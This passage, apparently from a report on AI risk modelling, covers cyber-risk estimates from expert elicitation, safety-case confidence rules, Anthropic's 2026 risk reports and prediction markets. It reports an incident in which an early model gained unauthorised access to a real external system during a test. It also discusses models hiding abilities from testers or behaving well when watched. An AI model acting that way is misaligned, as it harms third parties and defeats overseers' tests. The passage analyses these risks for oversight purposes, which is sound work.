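No factor rises by more than half, but the damage almost triples because the factors multiply. The last column therefore gives each factor's share of the increase on a logarithmic scale. For attempts, the share is ln 1.5 / ln 2.97, or 37%.

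Attackers may have more than one way to complete a stage. If they can try two independent methods with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, they complete the stage with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58. If trying one method rules out the other, the probability is at most 0.4.

SaferAI represents these relationships in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend directly on others. The benchmark scores are at the top, and the probability of completing a stage depends on a score and on success at the previous stage. An analyst can enter a new model's scores and get a new risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

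The experts' ranges can matter as much as their best guesses. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution with a mean of

(a + 4m + b)/6,

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. If the most likely damage is $1 million but it could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $10 million, the mean is about $2.4 million.

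In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. This gives the experts equal weight, as in a linear pool, and keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attempts a year with a success probability of 0.05, and another expects 3,000 with a probability of 0.25. Their forecasts are 50 and 750 successful attacks a year, an average of 400. Averaging each factor first would give 2,000 attempts and a probability of 0.15, or 300 successful attacks, because it would partly combine one expert's number of attempts with the other's success probability.

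### The 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried the expert step on one stage of an attack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity specialists that a group without AI had a 25% chance of success, then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition problems. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by the fastest human team's solving time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for these five. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

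The specialists put the chances at 30–35% with the models available at the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide mainly because they worked in two groups that reached different views. After discussing a task that had taken the fastest team four hours, three members of the more worried group estimated 55% to 60%. Two members of the more sceptical group said 33%.

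The worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The sceptical group argued that competition problems are neat and isolated while real operations are messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The same benchmark result multiplied the worried group's estimated odds of success by about 4 and the sceptical group's by about 1.5.

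Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and they don't expect more competition-style benchmarks to close it.

The pilot's figures are weak evidence. Only seven specialists completed the exercise, and the researchers discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood the question. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which some felt had pushed their estimates upwards. The discussions also had a large effect. One person lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, perhaps because the others had cleared up a misunderstanding or had pressured an outlier.

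### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The models use Cybench and BountyBench as indicators. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

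The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol, with a discussion led by superforecasters between rounds. But they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different roles. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

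The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This pattern may arise partly because the experts didn't know what stronger models could do. But probabilities can't exceed 1, so experts have less room to disagree about them.

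Some experts who disagreed with their colleagues gave wider ranges, as might be expected, but others hardly adjusted theirs. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. A model that could solve every task on both benchmarks would raise it further. None of the four factors was the main cause across all the scenarios.

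The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the calculated damage fell. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, the most likely damage was $1 million and the mean was $2.4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.8 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls by more than half, to about $1.1 million, even though the expert thinks AI makes a typical attack more damaging.

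Phishing had the largest increase from current AI, but neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. That result therefore depends much more on what the simulated experts already believed about AI than on the scores.

The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between the human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the estimate of total risk would be 37 times too low, even with perfect probabilities. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

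The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, even though their instructions said that it could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes as the models became more capable, but the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern, so they gave the least warning about the models that the human experts found hardest to assess.

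Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions at this stage, but they think the results can still help people compare risks and decide which defences to improve first. That seems reasonable within a single scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the simulated experts' narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others. A company with a release threshold in dollars would need the absolute figures, which are the least reliable part of the results. The "current" models in the study are also a year old, so the estimates for more capable models may now be more relevant.

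### One estimate or many?

SaferAI's main argument for splitting a risk into parts is that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Benchmarks usually test narrow abilities too, so they are easier to match with one stage of an attack than with the whole attack. A detailed model also shows which stages stop most attackers and exactly where experts disagree.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that detailed models have disadvantages. A detailed model leaves out methods of attack that nobody has listed, which an expert answering a broad question might allow for. Experts may also imagine a different method at each stage, so that the combined estimate doesn't describe any attack that could really happen. They therefore avoid splitting a stage when they have good data on how often attackers complete it but not on how attackers do so.

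Fabien Roger, who had reviewed the pilot paper, raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Jakub Kryś of SaferAI. Roger expected experts to give better estimates if they were given a detailed description of a new model and asked directly how much damage it would do in a year, because they would then know far more about the model than its benchmark scores. Roger also argued that the number of attacks could rise sharply once a type of attack became very profitable, and that simply multiplying separate estimates might not account for this. But Roger still wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if necessary, so that other people could check them.

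SaferAI's methodology paper partly accepts the point about profitable attacks, acknowledging that its models don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success. More people would presumably attack if they were more likely to succeed.

Whether splitting improves accuracy depends on how large the errors are and whether they have a common cause. Suppose a direct estimate of the damage is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and each narrow estimate by a factor of 1.5:

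| Method | Typical error if the errors are independent | Error if all the estimates are wrong in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | factor of 3 | factor of 3 |
| Four narrow estimates | factor of 2.2 | factor of 5.1 |
| Ten narrow estimates | factor of 3.6 | factor of 58 |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so four narrow estimates combined are more accurate than one direct estimate. Ten combined are less accurate, even though each is twice as accurate as the direct one. If an expert is too optimistic about AI at every stage, splitting the estimate makes the result worse with either four or ten stages.

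SaferAI's studies didn't test the narrow estimates against direct ones on questions with known answers. For a decision about one model, Roger's approach seems better, because the company knows much more about the model than its scores. Splitting seems more useful for deciding what to test or defend, and for estimating the risk from models that don't exist yet. A company could do both, starting with the direct estimate so that the detailed calculation doesn't influence it. A large difference between the two would be a reason to look for a missing route or a bad assumption.

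### What the models leave out

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. Once models can solve every task, the risk estimate stops rising, even if the next model is much more capable. Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards more realistic, open-ended tests, such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

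Another problem is that a model which is unexpectedly good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at the others. Suppose the probability of completing each of three stages is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If the stages vary independently, the average probability of completing all three is 0.125. If they are all high or all low, it is 0.185, about 50% higher. SaferAI accounts for part of this effect by linking the stages to benchmark scores and by drawing all the values in a run from one expert, but it doesn't model the uncertainty that remains within each expert's estimates. That would be difficult because ten factors have 45 pairs that could be correlated.

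The tests may be the largest source of shared error. If the testers didn't draw out a model's full abilities, or the model hid some of them, every factor that depends on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh all the other uncertainties in their models. In the worked example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is much more capable than its scores suggest and would cause $1.5 billion of damage a year. The expected annual damage then rises from $297 million to $538 million.

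The nine scenarios also cover only part of the risk from cyberattacks, and the networks leave out methods that nobody thought of. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current models may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is of limited use to a company that has to show a system is safe enough. SaferAI's figures may not be a true lower bound, because the cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to a model's abilities and that defences don't improve, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

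The estimates probably also omit rare disasters. The experts estimate average damage and their uncertainty about that average. Murray and colleagues doubt that people can allow for extreme events intuitively. If one in 1,000 successful attacks cost $5 billion, it would add $5 million to the average, far more than the $1 million in the example. The researchers recommend modelling such events separately.

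### Other approaches

Splitting an accident into smaller events and estimating the probability of each is much older than AI risk modelling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on reactor accidents, in 1975. The technique, called probabilistic risk assessment, assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for a general-purpose AI system.

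Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the technique for AI in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through four groups of features: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system's features and backwards from the damage. To estimate how likely a harm is, they multiply three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

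The result is a broad band instead of an exact probability. For example, if the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, their product would be 0.0009, and the assessors might report a likelihood of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The band avoids overstating the estimate's precision. But if a company's threshold were 1 in 2,000, it couldn't use the band to decide whether to release the system.

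The adapted technique is better suited than SaferAI's to finding overlooked dangers, because it searches systematically instead of starting with a few familiar scenarios. SaferAI's researchers object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A company could use the adapted technique to search for dangers and then model the most serious ones in detail.

Jackson and colleagues have also proposed a Bayesian network for judging whether a cyber risk has crossed a set threshold. It includes defences, which SaferAI's models leave fixed. But a standard Bayesian network can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other, and it can become too large to manage. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

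### What remains unsolved

A September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, who include developers of all three of these approaches, lists many open problems. They report no consensus on which model structure suits which risk, or on how many scenarios are enough. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data could support more complex models. Even the no-AI baseline is becoming harder to estimate, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that leave no clear trace.

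The paper suggests building several models with different assumptions. If they gave very different figures for the damage but all ranked the same defence first, a company could have some confidence in the ranking. However, models that all used the same benchmarks and simulated experts could easily produce the same wrong answer.

Participants mostly wanted developers to update risk models when the evidence changed, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates. This would require a record of the assumptions behind each estimate to show which ones the new evidence had undermined.

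The hardest problem is checking whether the risk models are right, since the catastrophes they are meant to predict haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues propose testing individual parts of a risk model, using randomised trials that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. SaferAI's researchers hope to record their predictions before such trials begin.

The pilot's two groups made predictions different enough to test in a trial. For a model that could solve the four-hour task, the worried group expected the success rate to rise from 25% to about 58%. A trial with about 35 attempts with AI and 35 without would detect a rise that large about 80% of the time. The sceptical group expected a rise to 33%, which would take about 500 attempts of each kind to detect as reliably. A small trial could therefore support the worried group's prediction if it found a large effect, but it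 couldn't show that AI gives no help. The sceptical group might also object that volunteers working on a set task in a laboratory are very different from a real criminal operation.

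## How do safety cases and release decisions combine judgement with tests?

A risk model estimates how much harm an AI system might do. Before a release, somebody also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a safety case lays out that argument so others can check each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

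### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks", and breaks it into narrower sub-claims until evidence can support each one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method also requires assessors to write down side-claims (conditions that a step in the reasoning depends on) and defeaters (doubts that could overturn part of the argument).

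Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to a model that might help with cyberattacks. A developer can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so one claim is that it would take at most seven days to detect a new kind and take the model offline. This rests on three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
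- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay. The evidence for the last sub-claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure. This evidence has its own side-claim, which is that the test resembled real conditions. One defeater is that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

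Assessors check the logic and try to answer doubts before they estimate any probabilities. If a doubt remains, they have to show that its risk is small enough to accept. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult even in their small example. To accept a doubt about monitoring speed, the developer would have to estimate the damage from an attack that nobody can yet describe.

### From the parts to the whole

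Experts then give each part a probability of being true, in light of its evidence. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for combining these. If c is the confidence in a part and d = 1 − c is the doubt, the product rule is

confidence in the whole = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

and the sum-of-doubts rule is

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

The product rule assumes that the parts are independent. The sum of doubts gives a minimum for overall confidence that holds however the parts are related. This minimum is exact only when no two doubts can be true together. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly call it exact when the doubts are independent.

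The seven-day claim has seven components: three sub-claims with their evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that joins them. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer that is equally confident in every component needs about 99.3% confidence in each. If p is that confidence, the product rule (p⁷ = 0.95) gives 0.9927 and the sum of doubts (7p − 6 = 0.95) gives 0.9929. With 95% confidence in each component, the developer's confidence in the whole would be 70% under the product rule and could be as low as 65% under the sum of doubts.

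A complete safety case is much larger. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9% confidence. Even 99.3% is hard to justify, because an expert calibrated at that level is wrong only once in about 140 judgements, and checking that calibration would take a record of several hundred judgements.

Dependence between the components could make the target easier to reach. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and removal, so if one works, the others probably do too. In the extreme case, where all seven components are true together or false together, 95% confidence in each gives 95% in the whole. But a developer would need evidence for that dependence, and an assessor without such evidence should use the minimum.

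### Several arguments for one claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low values for large arguments and largely ignore how the arguments work. They now choose the rule according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. These are their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

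| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Rule | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities | 0.76 |
| Each covers one of three equally important situations | Average | 0.85 |
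| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

For the third row, they assume that the second and third sub-claims have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 if the earlier ones are true.

The new rules don't raise confidence in the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that all three of its steps are needed and that each estimate assumes the previous step succeeded, so multiplying the estimates is correct. With Barrett and colleagues' invented probabilities, this gives a confidence of only 22% in the three steps together.

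Separate arguments for the same claim can help much more. Suppose testing makes an assessor 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code makes her 90% confident of the same thing. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, and her confidence rises to 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this 99.5% by her confidence in the side-claim that the two arguments are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, lower than the 95% she had from testing alone. A second argument for the claim shouldn't lower her confidence. Their rule treats her confidence in the program as zero if the arguments overlap, but in that case she would still have the 95% from testing. Counting that case gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 99%.

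Shared weaknesses are the bigger danger for AI systems. Behavioural tests and a period of monitored use could both fail as evidence if the model can detect when it is being watched. If the tests give 95% confidence, monitored use gives 90%, and there is a 4% chance of a flaw that defeats both, the combined confidence is about 96%, hardly better than the tests alone. Dependence between arguments lowers confidence when they are meant to back each other up, although it raises confidence when a claim needs all of them to be true.

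The averaging rule can also hide one very weak sub-claim among many strong ones, as Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed when they examined twelve methods for NASA. The average can also depend on how the assessor divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and say that checking the logic first would have ruled out the very weak sub-claim. Weighting each part by its share of the risk, as their general formula does, would also prevent the jump to 90.9%.

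### What a number adds and what it hides

Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are most useful for comparing arguments, finding weak parts and deciding where more testing is worthwhile. They mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also concede that numbers can do harm. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that didn't reflect their engineers' worries about cold weather.

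A number for confidence also shows how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in 100,000, is 95% confident in the argument, and would put the risk at 1 in 100 without it. The overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so making the argument's own estimate even lower would achieve almost nothing.

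However, high confidence after a test can make the test look more informative than it was. In an example with invented numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby consider software tests whose marking scheme may be faulty. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software passes 33% of the time, so a pass has a Bayes factor of only 3. An assessor who was 98.5% confident in the software before the test should be 99.5% confident after a pass. Assurance 2.0 asks assessors to consider the Bayes factor when they examine evidence. But only the posterior goes into the calculation for the whole case, so the final number doesn't show how much of the confidence came from judgement and how much from tests.

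Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object more broadly that a probability doesn't show how strong the knowledge behind it is. A probability of 0.95 could come from thousands of trials or from a guess. They would instead mark each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain". To call a claim true, assessors need consistent and representative evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a recognised method, and a source without a conflict of interest. If there is a conflict, a trusted outsider must verify the evidence, so a developer's unchecked tests of its own model would not be enough.

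Under Hafver and colleagues' rules, one uncertain sub-claim that the argument needs makes the whole case uncertain, and they think nobody should accept an uncertain case. The only exception is an assumption that somebody can enforce or monitor. These rules would probably block the release of most advanced AI models, and they treat a small doubt the same as a serious one. Hafver and colleagues also haven't tried the method on a real case yet. Their criteria would still be useful alongside a probability, because they would show a decision-maker which estimates are mostly opinion.

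Practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, 13 of whom viewed these methods negatively and one positively. The one with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful priors.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They list hazards early and change the design to reduce them. The AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues reviewed mostly try to justify a finished model by arguing that its developer can't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft's safety depends on the decisions engineers made throughout its development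 as well as on its test results.

They warn that the result could be "paper safety", where a document only confirms a decision the company has already made. They also think the success of safety cases in other industries doesn't support using them in AI if developers use none of the methods behind that success.

This criticism is fair for a case that consists mainly of tests, since tests may miss rare failures and the model may behave differently when tested. The problem would be harder to fix than Feakins and colleagues suggest. Aircraft engineers know a lot about how metal fails, but AI developers often can't predict which training choices will produce which behaviour. A list of hazards from early in training could itself become mere paperwork. If developers recorded why they made each important training decision and what they expected to happen, later tests could at least show where those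 expectations were wrong.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic's policy now relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it. The company makes that argument in a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has the structure of a safety case, with numbered claims, supporting claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four lines of reasoning support it:

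| Basis | How likely the misalignment is, on this basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests and other assessments of these models | Unlikely |

This comes closer than most developers' statements to showing how much weight judgement and tests each carry, because Anthropic uses the same word for its direct assessment of the models as for its experience with earlier ones. But the words don't determine how the four lines combine. Suppose "unlikely" means 0.20 and "somewhat unlikely" means 0.35. If the four lines have independent weaknesses, the probabilities multiply to about 0.005, but if their weaknesses overlap completely, the combined probability is 0.20. "Very unlikely" would fairly describe the first figure but not the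 second.

Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping to make weapons. A precaution like this amounts to applying safeguards even when the probability that the model has reached the threshold is low. For example, if wrongly leaving out the safeguards would be 19 times as bad as wrongly applying them, they should be applied once that probability exceeds 0.05.

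For biological and chemical weapons, the current thresholds are CB-1, meaningful help for someone with basic training to make a known weapon, and CB-2, replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The summary gives no probability for either threshold. Anthropic had also been uncertain about Mythos 5.1, and a reader can't tell whether that uncertainty was 5% or 40%.

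Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. The approach is reasonable for two similar models, but any mistake in assessing the first carries over to the second. Small differences can also add up. If each of eight successors were 10% more capable than the model before it, the last would be more than twice as capable as the model Anthropic originally assessed.

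Judgement had the most weight in deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The tests had saturated, and Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes the process around such decisions. One team assesses the model, another criticises the assessment, the officer in charge of the policy receives both, and the chief executive decides. These checks could catch a bad argument but couldn't add information missing from the survey. METR concluded that the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for this risk.

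For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's summary cites measurements instead of a survey. It reports that they don't show AI doubling the speed of the company's development over a sustained period, and that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. A measured threshold is an improvement because outsiders could check it, but staff still have to judge how much of any speed-up is due to AI. Suppose development is going 2.4 times as fast as before. If staff think hiring and extra computing power account for a factor of 1.3, AI accounts for 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2. If they think those account for only 1.1, AI accounts for 2.2, which is above it. The summary gives neither the measured speed-up nor the estimate of what would have happened without AI.

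### What outside reviewers add

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released an internal review and one by METR alongside the report. When it later revised its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and published an account of how its two reviews differed. Such accounts let readers see which new information changed an assessor's mind.

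Reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

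Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early-warning threshold should come before serious danger. But a single rating of "low" isn't enough, because it leaves out the second conclusion. A company could put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 and the probability of having crossed the threshold at 0.40. The second probability would be the reason to add new safeguards.

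Agreement with a rating doesn't validate the reasoning behind it. METR accepted the February rating largely because of other evidence. It didn't quantify that evidence, but it did say which parts changed its conclusion. Developers could easily say which evidence changed their own conclusions.

### An incident that went unnoticed for seven months

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", partly because its assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But in January, an early version of that model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

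Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this and three similar incidents. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident, which staff found while gathering material for METR.

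Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the higher misalignment rating in August to greater uncertainty after the incidents Anthropic had disclosed. The incidents don't prove that the February rating was wrong, because even a model with no harmful aims might attack a system it believed was simulated. According to thezvi, Anthropic made roughly this argument in a letter to Congress, blaming a configuration mistake, but later retracted the argument.

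A recorded prior would have made this easier to settle. Suppose that in February Anthropic had recorded a 0.01 probability that the model had dangerous goals, a 0.50 chance that a model with such goals would cause an incident like this within six months, and a 0.05 chance that a model without them would. The Bayes factor would be 10, and the incident would raise the probability of dangerous goals to 0.09. If Anthropic had put the chance for a model without such goals at 0.40, because configuration mistakes are common, the probability would rise only to 0.012. A company that makes these estimates after an incident can choose whichever figure suits it. Anthropic should also count the four incidents as little more than one piece of evidence, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

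A separate forecast about monitoring would have been even more useful. If Anthropic had given a 0.90 probability to discovering any such incident within a month, the January case would have counted as a clear miss. It would have shown that the company was worse at detecting problems than it thought, whatever the model's goals were. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* contains another example of a problem the company missed. Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, and changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result.

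Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

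## How do prediction markets combine beliefs and test results?

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price, read as a probability, changes as they trade. This happens without anyone centrally deciding whose judgement counts and how far a test should change it, which somebody has to do in a safety case.

In the running example, a contract could pay $1 if the claim that the agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 tasks is true, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 10 cents, the market's probability for the claim is 0.10. Incident records could settle the contract soon after release.

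### From beliefs to a price

A trader who thinks the claim is more probable than the price implies expects to profit by buying, and one who thinks it is less probable expects to profit by selling. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, worked out the resulting price for traders with constant risk aversion, whose appetite for a given bet doesn't depend on how rich they are. Such a trader buys

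(1/c) × (log-odds of the trader's belief − log-odds of the price)

contracts, where c measures the trader's dislike of risk and a negative number means selling. The price settles where purchases equal sales. At that point its log-odds are a weighted average of the traders' log-odds, with weights proportional to 1/c, so the price is the logarithmic pool of their beliefs.

If the three experts trade with each other and 1/c is $100 for each, the price is 0.103:

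| Trader | Belief | Trade | Result if the claim is true | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.02 | sells 173 | −$155 | +$18 |
| Outside evaluator | 0.10 | sells 3 | −$3 | +$0.33 |
| Academic critic | 0.40 | buys 176 | +$158 | −$18 |

In a survey, the engineer could say 0.02 at no cost. Here she has to risk $155 on it.

The weights come from the traders' willingness to take risks. If the engineer were willing to bet twice as much as each of the others, the price would fall to 0.069, whether she was well informed or reckless. Richer people can usually afford larger bets, and Pennock and Wellman (1996) say in *Toward a Market Model for Bayesian Inference* that relative wealth and risk aversion determine each trader's influence.

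If traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting, the price is exactly the linear pool of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If each expert starts with $1,000, the price is 0.173. When the contract settles, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability the trader gave to what happened, divided by the market's probability for it. If the claim is false, the engineer ends up with $1,185, the evaluator with $1,089 and the critic with $726. If it is true, they have $115, $577 and $2,308. Good forecasters therefore gain influence over later prices without an analyst having to score them on seed questions, which Cooke's method requires. But a trader who arrives with a fortune from another business has a large weight from the start.

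Pennock and Wellman's result also assumes that traders can't move the price by themselves, and that a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. The second assumption fails for an engineer who owns shares in the company. If her shares would lose $100 in value when the agent proved harmful, she would want 100 more contracts as insurance. The price would rise from 0.103 to 0.138, although nobody's belief had changed.

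The consensus also depends on the betting rules. In 1959, economists proposed a scheme based on racetrack betting, in which each person bets a fixed budget and the winners share the pot. The consensus probability of each outcome is the share of the money bet on it. When two bettors have equal budgets, the one whose probabilities are closer to even alone determines the consensus. If the evaluator and the critic used this scheme, the consensus would be 0.40, and it would stay there if the evaluator lowered her probability from 0.10 to 0.001. Pennock and Wellman attribute this to the fixed budgets, which their own model doesn't have.

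### Adding a test result

Suppose the company publishes the clean result from 3,000 tasks, and every trader agrees that its Bayes factor is 0.05. The odds implied by the price are multiplied by 0.05. The price falls to 0.0057 if the traders have constant risk aversion and to 0.0103 if they are Kelly bettors. An analyst would get the same figures by pooling the experts' beliefs and then updating on the result. The price can change without any trades, because every trader revises the price at which they would be willing to trade.

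The price also reflects traders' disagreement about the test. Suppose the engineer, the evaluator and the critic put the chance that a harmful agent would recognise the test and behave well at 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50 respectively. In the market with constant risk aversion, the price then falls only from 0.103 to 0.019, which is still above the release threshold of 0.01. The odds fall by a factor of about 6 instead of 20. A company could read this factor as the traders' combined estimate of how strong the test's evidence was, if no other news arrived at the same time and nobody had traded on the result before publication.

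A market can also run on the test result, which makes it a prediction evaluation with money at stake. Before the test, the three experts' beliefs imply probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.62 that the agent will get through all 3,000 tasks, and their logarithmic pool is 0.90. The contract pays out as soon as the evaluator marks the last task, so this market produces a track record much faster than a market on accidents.

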